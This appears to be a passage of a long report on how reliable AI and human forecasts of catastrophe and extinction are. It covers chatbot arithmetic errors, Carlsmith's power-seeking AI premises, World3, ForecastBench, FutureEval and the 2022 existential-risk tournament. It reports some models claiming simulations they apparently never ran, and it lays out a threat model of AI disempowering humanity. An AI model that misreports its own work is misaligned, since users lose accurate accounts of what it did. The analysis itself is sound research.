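The final estimate in the reply was 7%, which the model described as a "central value", though it was neither 10.6% nor the middle of the interval. The estimate was for "the end of this century", but the calculation had covered 100 years. For the 74 years that remain after 2026, the formula gives about 8%.

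### Results that don't come from the formula

Other replies in the poll show why it is worth redoing the arithmetic. GPT-5.5 pro assumed that computing power grows exponentially at a rate of 0.30 a year for 30 years, and that the yearly risk grows with it. Its formula was:

Expected number of catastrophes = *h* × *C*₀ × *p*ₐ × *p*ₑ × (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*

The inputs were *h* = 10⁻⁹ for the danger per unit of computing, *C*₀ = 10⁶ units at the start, *p*ₐ = 0.05 for a failure of alignment, *p*ₑ = 0.20 for a failure ending in catastrophe, *r* = 0.30 and *T* = 30. The reply gave a result of 0.01, or a 1% chance of catastrophe. The correct result is 0.27, or a chance of about 24%, because e⁹ is about 8,103. The sensitivity checks are also wrong. Making *h* ten times as large should raise the chance to 93%, but the reply gave 9%.

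Someone who wanted reassurance could easily have quoted the 1% as the output of a transparent mathematical model. OpenAI's newer, stronger models may well avoid this mistake, but correct arithmetic would not have shown whether *h* is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹².

Kimi K2.5 Fast correctly calculated 58%, then cut it to 27% to allow for overlap between misuse and unintended consequences. The formula had already subtracted the overlap expected if the two were independent, and even the largest overlap its inputs allow would lower the result only to 54%. Claude Opus 4.7 multiplied four probabilities to get 2.7%, then gave a headline estimate of 14% to 23%, partly on the grounds that it was taking severity into account, although the severity of a disaster doesn't affect how likely it is. In both cases the user had forbidden such adjustments, and the final estimate is closer to an unexplained judgment than to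 the output of a formula.

Some replies describe simulations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reply describes 10,000 random draws with a median near 6%, but includes neither the code nor the widths of the distributions, so nobody can reproduce the result. Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable* describes how the site collects answers in a fixed format (a vote plus reasoning) and mentions no tool for running code.

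GPT-5.5's reply contains better evidence that it ran no such simulation. It multiplied 0.85, 0.7, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65 to get 12.8%, and reported that random sampling around these values raised the average to about 14%. If the draws are independent, the average of a product equals the product of the averages, so sampling should have given about 12.8% again. If the five values were the peaks or midpoints of the distributions, the average would have been lower, because bell-shaped distributions between 0 and 1 that center on values above 0.5 have longer tails on the low side. The average could have risen only if the draws depended on each other, and GPT-5.5 didn't describe any such link. As with the addition example in Anthropic's research, the written account probably doesn't describe what the program did.

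### Carlsmith's chain of premises

People also break the question into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the worry that advanced AI systems would seek power over people because power helps with almost any goal. He set out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

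Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked, later recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities. The last column has the superforecasters' medians from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
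| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
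| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

The chain is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree, which they might not discover by comparing only overall estimates such as "5%" and "1%". The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, which doubles the product, and much lower probabilities to the last three, which divides it by about 50. The widest gap, a factor of eight, is over whether AI systems that had already done enormous damage would go on to disempower everyone.

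The superforecasters' overall estimate in the table is five times the product of their medians. This isn't necessarily an error, because the median of many people's products needn't equal the product of their medians. In an earlier round, the median overall estimate was 0.3%, lower than the 0.9% product of the medians. But some individuals clearly weren't just multiplying. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to about 0.4%, but they put the overall chance at 15%, perhaps to allow for catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises.

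Other reviewers of the report gave estimates that varied even more, although they worked from the same chain of premises. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall probability at 0.00002%, and Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, put it above 77%.

Carlsmith says he doesn't think his premises are precise enough to "forecast" in the way a prediction market requires. The result ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10%, though the updated report leaves the six probabilities unchanged.

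Carlsmith also discusses biases that come with long chains of premises. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every added premise pushes the result down. Someone who assigns 80% to each of ten nearly certain premises gets a product of only 11%. People may also estimate the later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, many things we now believe about human caution would have turned out wrong. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises holding, so the product is a lower bound. As a partial check, Carlsmith reworded the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he doubted that this removed much bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of six.

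Like most of the replies in the Opper poll, his estimate is still a formula whose inputs come from judgment, not data. It differs from those replies in that he argued for each input at length, reported how unstable the inputs were, and put his name to them. This makes the estimate easier to criticize but doesn't show that it is accurate.

### World3 and scenarios without probabilities

A computation can be real without producing a probability. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) used a computer model called World3 to study how population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution affect one another. Its equations describe feedback between these quantities. For example, more industry produces more food and goods but uses up resources faster, which eventually makes industry more expensive to run. The team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the model under several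 sets of assumptions.

Readers can check a smaller calculation in the same book. Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years if use had stayed constant, but it was growing by 2.6% a year. When use grows at a steady rate *r*, a reserve lasts ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years, where *s* is the number of years it would last at constant use and ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 95 years for chromium, and 154 years if reserves are five times as large. Both match the book's figures. In a more detailed model that included prices, substitutes and better mining technology, chromium lasted 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only 20 years.

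World3's results are conditional in the same way. In many runs, industry and population grow, overshoot what the planet can support, and collapse. In one run, population stops growing in 1975 and industrial capital stops growing in 1985. The collapse doesn't happen in that run, though resource shortages eventually reduce output. The model calculates what follows if people behave in a certain way, but it has no term for how likely they are to behave that way.

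Readers took the runs as predictions anyway. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) puts some of the blame on the book, which included caveats but clearly warned that disaster would follow unless people changed how they lived. It also cites a 1976 examination which found that the model was very sensitive to some parameters, so the modelers had to tune them to get the published results.

*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) mentions similar doubts about how robust such models' long-term predictions are, and supporters' reply that most runs end in collapse under varying assumptions. That is some evidence that collapse doesn't depend on one delicate assumption. But the share of runs that end in collapse is not a probability, because the researchers chose which runs to make. Adding ten runs with strict population control would lower the share without changing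 the actual risk of collapse.

Adding random variation doesn't solve this. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes 200 simulations of each of several imagined futures, with each run covering 1,000 years. Civilization never collapsed in the scenarios called "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden", but it collapsed nearly 10 times per run on average in "Big Brother". Each result is a proper calculation within its scenario. Calculating the chance that our own civilization collapses would also require knowing how likely each scenario is, which the simulations can't show.

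A chatbot that wrote and ran a program like World3 would therefore have computed something. If it then gave a 30% chance of collapse, the reader would need to ask where the probabilities of the scenarios came from.

### Forecasters who don't calculate

A fair objection is that these requirements are too strict, since skilled human forecasters often have no explicit model. A superforecaster may begin with a base rate, read the news, and settle on 7% because 5% feels too low and 10% too high. Nobody else could reproduce that last step, but superforecasters earned their name by making accurate predictions.

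The objection is correct but incomplete. These forecasters, like the doctor who judges patients' chances well by instinct, show that a forecast can be reliable without being computed. The same must be true of AI systems, and it would be unfair to reject a language model's forecast only because the model can't show its working. But a superforecaster's track record gives us a reason to trust the forecast even without sourced inputs. A chatbot's unexplained 10% for human extinction has neither a track record nor sourced inputs to support it.

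Computation is not sufficient either. Trinity Large Thinking's formula is correct arithmetic on numbers without a source, and the same numbers give anything from 0.75% to 98.7% depending on two assumptions about structure. A calculation establishes a probability by itself only when the inputs and the structure are already well known, as they are for the 1 in 36 chance of rolling two sixes. Neither is well known for the end of civilization.

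A calculation lets readers find mistakes. A reader with a pocket calculator can discover that GPT-5.5 pro's 1% should have been 24%. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive once rather than 15 times can change that assumption and see the estimate fall. When a source gives only a percentage, readers can only accept it, reject it, or check the source's track record.

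## Which AI forecasters have a track record?

By late 2026, hundreds of AI forecasting systems had public scores on questions that were unresolved when the systems answered, and the best were about as accurate as top human forecasters. Most of the scored questions concerned ordinary events weeks or months away, such as elections, fuel prices and car deliveries. Language models given only the question, a setup closer to how people use chatbots, have a much weaker record.

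### How a record is made

A track record requires forecasts fixed in advance, rules that define what counts as a "yes", and one scoring rule for everyone, such as the Brier score. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, and anyone can score well on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Organizers therefore usually compare a forecaster with others who answered the same questions, with a market price, or with the base rate.

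Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts by systems from three companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, next to forecasts by experts and by users of the forecasting website Metaculus. Readers can start to build a track record from these by checking which questions have since resolved.

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often test their systems on past events, a method called backtesting. These tests can leak the answers, because a model trained on text from 2025 may have read who won an election in 2024. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites research in which models told to forget later events did not behave as if they had never learned of them.

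Search can leak answers too. A system looking for news from before an event may find an article that the publisher updated afterward, or one with the wrong date in the search index. Even without a leak, developers who try many versions of a system on the same past questions tend to keep whichever version happens to suit those questions.

Average scores don't always reveal that a model has already seen the answers to forecasting questions. Li and colleagues tested language models on events from before and after a date chosen to separate what the models might remember from what they couldn't. The Claude models' average scores for the two periods differed by about 0.03 or less. But the researchers also sorted the questions by how much money people had bet on them, as a measure of prominence. Prominent events were no harder to predict than obscure ones before the date, but they were harder after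 it. We would expect this pattern if the models remembered major news from before the date.

Asking AI forecasters about future events is the surest protection against this kind of contamination. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, has no such risk because its questions don't have outcomes yet.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which are often about one-off events and come from forecasting sites and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

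In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, including the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Dataset questions suit AI systems because answering them mostly requires looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

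"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with either equal accuracy or a real difference too small to detect with the available data. The institute acknowledged that the margins of error overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

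The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and AI systems have since answered different questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions, but it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026. Until it publishes the results, every claim that an AI system matches superforecasters on ForecastBench depends on the 2024 forecasts alone.

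Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a stake in the result, made the same complaint in stronger terms. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone with little chance to update, although research has found that teams are more accurate than individuals. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had raised the opposite concern, that comparing one model with a crowd's median is unfair to the model because the median usually beats most of the crowd's members. Both are probably right, but the commenter's point matters less now because leading systems also combine several forecasts.

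Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment as much as the institute suggests. The institute's examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can get much of the answer to either question from a database.

Superforecasters had expected AI to win on ForecastBench fairly soon, partly because of the benchmark's design. In a February 2026 survey, their median forecast was that AI would win by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent who pointed out that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. This worry is reasonable because the leaderboard has hundreds of entries.

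### Did the systems beat the market price?

ForecastBench's market questions include the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, which is a strong hint. The superforecasters saw it too. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, so the model may have done little more than copy them.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined whether entrants added anything to the market price, comparing 527 entries with the market on 423,396 resolved forecasts. The analysis found that 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, some of the 527 entries would look better than the market by luck.

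The market price in this test came from the day the forecasts were due, while the price in the questions was ten days old. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. No entrant clearly beat the newer price, though some systems could have looked it up online. Dominus also worked out what an entrant would have scored by copying the older price exactly, and 69 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, about a quarter, did better than that, before allowing for luck.

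Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the current market. Their average squared errors were lower than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017, respectively, and both results would be statistically significant without the correction for multiple tests (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters three weeks earlier. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it was doing so well on many of the same questions.

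Dominus also explains a confusing change in the published scores. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system 75.8. By August the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. The superforecasters' predictions hadn't changed. The formula for market questions is

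Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(*C* + *d*))

where *d* is the forecaster's average squared error minus the market's, and *C* is the market's average squared error over all resolved questions. The superforecasters' *d* stayed at −0.0173, but *C* rose from 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index. Rankings on a given day are still valid, but a reader who compares indexes from different months could easily mistake harder questions for worse forecasting.

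The Financial Times tested an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system was about as accurate as the market, and in its reasoning for one meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment also reports that superforecasters did better, for example by keeping their forecast of a September 2025 cut, which did happen, at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The test is small because the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and a correct forecast of 100% improves the Brier score on a question by only 0.0064 compared with one of 92%.

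### FutureEval

Metaculus runs a competition called FutureEval in which professional forecasters and automated ones, or "bots", answer the same questions in the same season. The bots are therefore compared with new human forecasts instead of ones collected once and reused. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them.

In the spring of 2026, bots and ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, forecast on the same 99 questions. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had 90 minutes. Metaculus compared the professionals as a team with a team of the ten bots that did best on 198 other questions. Picking the bots by their results on the 99 shared questions would have favored those that had been lucky on them.

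On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the bot team's probability for the outcome that occurred and *h* is the professionals'. If *b* is 60% and *h* is 66%, the bots score −9.5.

| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
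| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer score of −0.26 comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. On a yes-or-no question, that score means the bots gave the actual outcome 99.7% of the probability the professionals gave it. The score a year earlier was −20.03, which meant 82%. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935).

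A sample of 99 questions couldn't detect a small gap. In the spring, the gap of −1.25 points had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either the professionals or the bots may be slightly better. The standard error was about 1.8 points. Confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would require a standard error about a third as large, which would take roughly 850 questions.

The claim that AI forecasters match professionals is also true only of the best bots, not the average entrant. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, about as far behind the professionals as the top bot team had been in 2024. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

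Individual bots' results also vary a lot from one tournament to the next. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to people and bots, a bot from Preseen finished third in the spring but was 40th partway through the summer. Other bots had moved up, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with Preseen, so he isn't neutral, but the standings are public.

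Some companies cite profits instead of scores. One founder told the blogger Scott Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. A profit like that would be hard to explain by luck alone, but it doesn't show that the system's probabilities are accurate in general. A trader chooses which questions to bet on, and a fast program can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week. We also hear less from founders whose systems lost money.

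### Calibration

A high rank doesn't show that a system is well calibrated, because the Brier score and the FutureEval score both combine calibration with discrimination. Suppose a model gives 95% to each of 100 events, and 75 of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.228. Someone who gave 75% every time would get a better score, 0.188.

In KalshiBench, an early test published in 2025, Nel gave leading language models 300 questions from Kalshi. According to Li and colleagues, the models were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than the base rate.

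Li and colleagues tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. Each model got only the text of the question, with no news, search or market price. The table covers questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. It includes about 1,500 questions for each model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had 1,152 usable answers.

| Model | Brier score | Score for always giving the base rate |
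|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 |

The Claude models' errors were 11% to 15% smaller than those of a forecaster who ignored the questions and gave every event the same probability. The larger Qwen model did about as well as that forecaster, and the smaller one did worse. The constant probability was the base rate for these same questions, so nobody could have known it exactly in advance. But an experienced forecaster could have guessed close to it. The constant forecast's score of 0.216 corresponds to about 32% of questions resolving one way and 68% the other, and Metaculus reports that about 70% of the questions on its main site resolve "no".

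The study's date boundary may not have kept all the answers out of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data, which the researchers list as ending in January 2026, half a year after the boundary. Any answers in the data don't seem to have helped much, since Opus 4.1, whose data end in March 2025, had the best score of the six models.

Anthropic has since released several newer models, which may well forecast better, but newer versions don't always improve. Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than Opus 4.1 on the questions both answered. On the 34 geopolitical questions among them, Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 and Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 (lower is better), though 34 questions are too few to support a strong conclusion.

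The models also tended to make their biggest errors on the same events. The average correlation between their squared errors was 0.62 on the later questions. Similar answers from three chatbots about a risk are therefore weaker evidence than similar answers from three independent sources.

Systems that search for information can be better calibrated. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which such systems came close to the calibration of a human crowd. Developers also correct calibration after a system produces its forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, adjust the result, and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. If events that a bot puts at 90% have happened only 80% of the time, the adjustment changes its next 90% forecast to 80%.

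The caps protect a bot from very low scores. Under FutureEval's rule, a bot that gives 0.1% to an event that happens scores 300 points lower than one that gives it 2%. But a bot with a floor of 2% reports 2% whether its forecast would otherwise have been 1% or 0.001%, so its small probabilities may reflect the floor more than the evidence.

### What a forecasting system does

Cassi's system breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It retrieves information and filters out what is irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make their own forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

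GreeneiBot2, which won FutureEval's spring 2026 bot tournament, works similarly. Its developer says it runs several research processes at once, including one that takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. The bot then checks its forecasts against the site's rules and combines several runs. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots that season, so a good system doesn't require a large company.

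Combining forecasts helps because the errors they don't share partly cancel out. Suppose ten forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.6. Averaging them leaves 0.6 + 0.4/10, or 64%, of the error variance of a single forecast, and adding more could never bring it below the 60% they share. Adding worse forecasters can undo the gain. In FutureEval's spring season, a team of the two best bots did better than the best bot alone, teams of up to ten did about equally well, and beyond that accuracy declined as more bots joined.

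Alexander tried two forecasting systems in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, FutureSearch's system had started three subordinate programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it estimated 7% and cited 212 sources.

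Preseen's system put the probability at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The system gave several reasons for its low estimate. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of research have failed to produce a vaccine. The project's own schedule left little time for trials and approval before 2040. Many people wouldn't bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness, and the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real decline would be hard to verify.

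The close agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any of the three is right, since the question won't resolve until 2040. The systems may have read the same articles and share underlying models. Alexander didn't treat their agreement as decisive. When he asked about a US-China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, they gave 1% and 2.2%. He hopes for such a treaty, and decided the question was too unlike the ones the systems had forecast well.

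### Why a record doesn't pass to a chat reply

A forecasting system's track record applies to its whole procedure, not to the language model alone, because changing one part of the procedure can greatly change the scores.

For ForecastBench, the institute runs its own baseline models on the same market questions with and without the market's price. Dominus reports a median Brier Index of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50% would score 50, and copying the price would have scored 70.9. These runs include older models and lack the tools of the leading systems, so they probably understate what a current chatbot can do. But someone who asks a chatbot about an event that no market covers has no price to give it, and the price made the largest difference in these runs.

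The amount of reasoning matters too. Metaculus ran eight language models twice with the same prompt in its spring tournament, once with standard settings and once with more reasoning. All eight did better with more reasoning. GPT-5.1's average score against Metaculus's other bots rose from 4.56 to 11.32. Chatbot users often can't tell which setting produced a reply.

Some of the forecasting bots' skill should carry over to chatbots, because a system can't forecast well if its underlying model reasons badly. Metaculus' own bots are fairly simple. They generally search the internet, follow a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and combine the results. The best of them came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th out of 173 in the spring of 2026. A chatbot that searches the web and reasons at length may forecast nearly as well.

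But even these simple bots get help that a chat reply usually lacks. Their prompt includes exact criteria for the outcome, today's date, a summary of the news, and instructions to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the question could resolve either way. A chat question such as "Will AI destroy us?" comes with none of this. It may also follow a long conversation, and Alexander complains that a chatbot may infer a user's opinion from earlier chats and repeat it back. Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval scores answers from ordinary conversations, so their leaderboards don't show how much chat answers differ in accuracy from the bots' forecasts.

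A track record applies only partly even to later versions of the same system. Metaculus let developers change their bots during the season, and Cassi refined its system between January and July. The published score measures the versions that made the forecasts, and a customer today may be using a different one.

A track record is also limited by the type of question it covers. Alexander's impression in July 2026 was that the best bots were slightly ahead of the best people in finance and slightly behind in everything else. Preseen's bot had beaten every human in a finance tournament on Metaculus, but it later dropped to 40th in the site's more varied Summer Cup.

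## Does accuracy on ordinary questions carry over to catastrophes?

The track records of the best AI forecasting systems come from elections, prices and other events that resolved within weeks or months. Some of that skill should help with questions about nuclear war or AI, which also require finding and weighing relevant facts, but nobody knows how much. The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which people forecast threats to humanity. Participants who did well on its near-term questions didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks than those who did badly.

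### What the tests leave out

Most tests of AI forecasters exclude rare and distant events on purpose. The questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 competition all resolved within four months. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends questions that resolve within a reasonable time and have a base rate that isn't too close to 0% or 100%. A question about human extinction by 2100 would meet neither requirement. These requirements make sense for comparing systems, since almost any system would get a near-perfect score on whether humanity will die out this month.

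Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that how well language models forecast depends on the kind of question, even for events that resolve soon. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that it is difficult to extrapolate from test results to real-world forecasting.

Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison between ordinary and extreme outcomes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) showed in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that state-of-the-art models were not calibrated for extreme wind speeds. Changing the training objective improved those forecasts but worsened calibration for common wind speeds. A good average score can hide poor forecasts of extremes because extremes make up so little of the average. *EVEREST* (2026), which describes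 a model for rare events such as solar flares, lists the extreme scarcity of the strongest flares as a limit on training and testing, although researchers can collect more data as flares recur.

### The arithmetic of small probabilities

Small probabilities are hard to test even for ordinary events. Suppose a system forecasts *n* independent events of the same kind, and none of them happens. If each had a true probability *p*, the chance of that result was (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

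(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

It takes about 300 trials without an event to show that a rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

An AI system could easily answer 3,000 questions about rare events, such as whether a particular bank will fail this month, and the test would be worth running. But the rule applies only if the trials are independent. Banks tend to fail together, so 3,000 banks surviving a calm month is closer to one observation than to 3,000.

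For catastrophes, the trials are usually years. Eighty years without the use of a nuclear weapon in war put an upper bound of about 3.7% on a constant yearly risk, or 31% per decade. Our species has survived for roughly 300,000 years, so the same rule puts the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 100,000. That bound may be too low, because only a species that has survived can count the years. The record also has no bearing on dangers that people have only recently created.

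The Brier score, the most common scoring rule, hardly penalizes errors in small probabilities. If an event's true chance is 0.1% and the forecast is 1%, the expected score is worse by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. Forecasting 51% for a fair coin brings a larger penalty, 0.0001. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about a small risk by a factor of ten without losing a place on a leaderboard. Logarithmic scores, like the one Metaculus uses, penalize the tenfold error about 34 times as much as the 51% forecast for the coin. But under either rule, the lower of two forecasts always scores better until an event happens.

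A higher forecast of extinction can never score better than a lower one, because if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that surviving to 2100 would hardly help anyone choose between forecasts of 3% and 0.4%. For someone who started out thinking the two were equally likely to be right, survival should raise the probability that the lower one is right from 50% to only 50.7%.

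The long wait for outcomes also makes long-term forecasts hard to check. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) notes that most existing ones were too vague to evaluate rigorously. The researchers it surveyed considered how well long-term forecasting works to be one of the more important questions in the field, and the least feasible to answer.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both after discussing them in teams. Participants could win prizes for persuasive reasoning.

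The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. There may be no event in recorded history that meets the definition of a catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades.

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The pandemic figures come from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and the totals from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

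| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
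| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |

The two groups' estimates were closest where they had historical records to work from. There are centuries of data on natural plagues, but none on AI systems killing large numbers of people. Both groups still had to use judgment about plagues. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the historical rate alone would imply about a 20% chance of such a plague by 2100. Both groups gave much lower estimates, presumably because medicine has improved.

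Forecasters also seem to have had trouble with long time spans. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calculates that the experts' median forecasts for an engineered pathogen imply a risk of 0.35% a year from 2030 to 2050 but only 0.05% a year for the rest of the century. The experts may have believed that the danger would decline, or they may have chosen a figure that felt right for each date without working out what it implied for the years in between.

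Months of discussion changed few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they faced little risk of an embarrassing result. It notes that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This fits the paper's explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be safe until it becomes far more capable.

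The experts may also not represent their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider extinction risks a priority. A commenter on the institute's announcement wrote that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to the subject. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

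In the summer of 2022, users of Metaculus, another group of practiced forecasters, put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30%. The superforecasters' median on a very similar question in the tournament was 9%. The gap has persisted. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, and attributed about 3 points of that to AI. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus attracts people who worry about such risks. If so, forecasters' estimates of extinction depend partly on which forecasters choose to answer.

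### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024, compared with median forecasts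 of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

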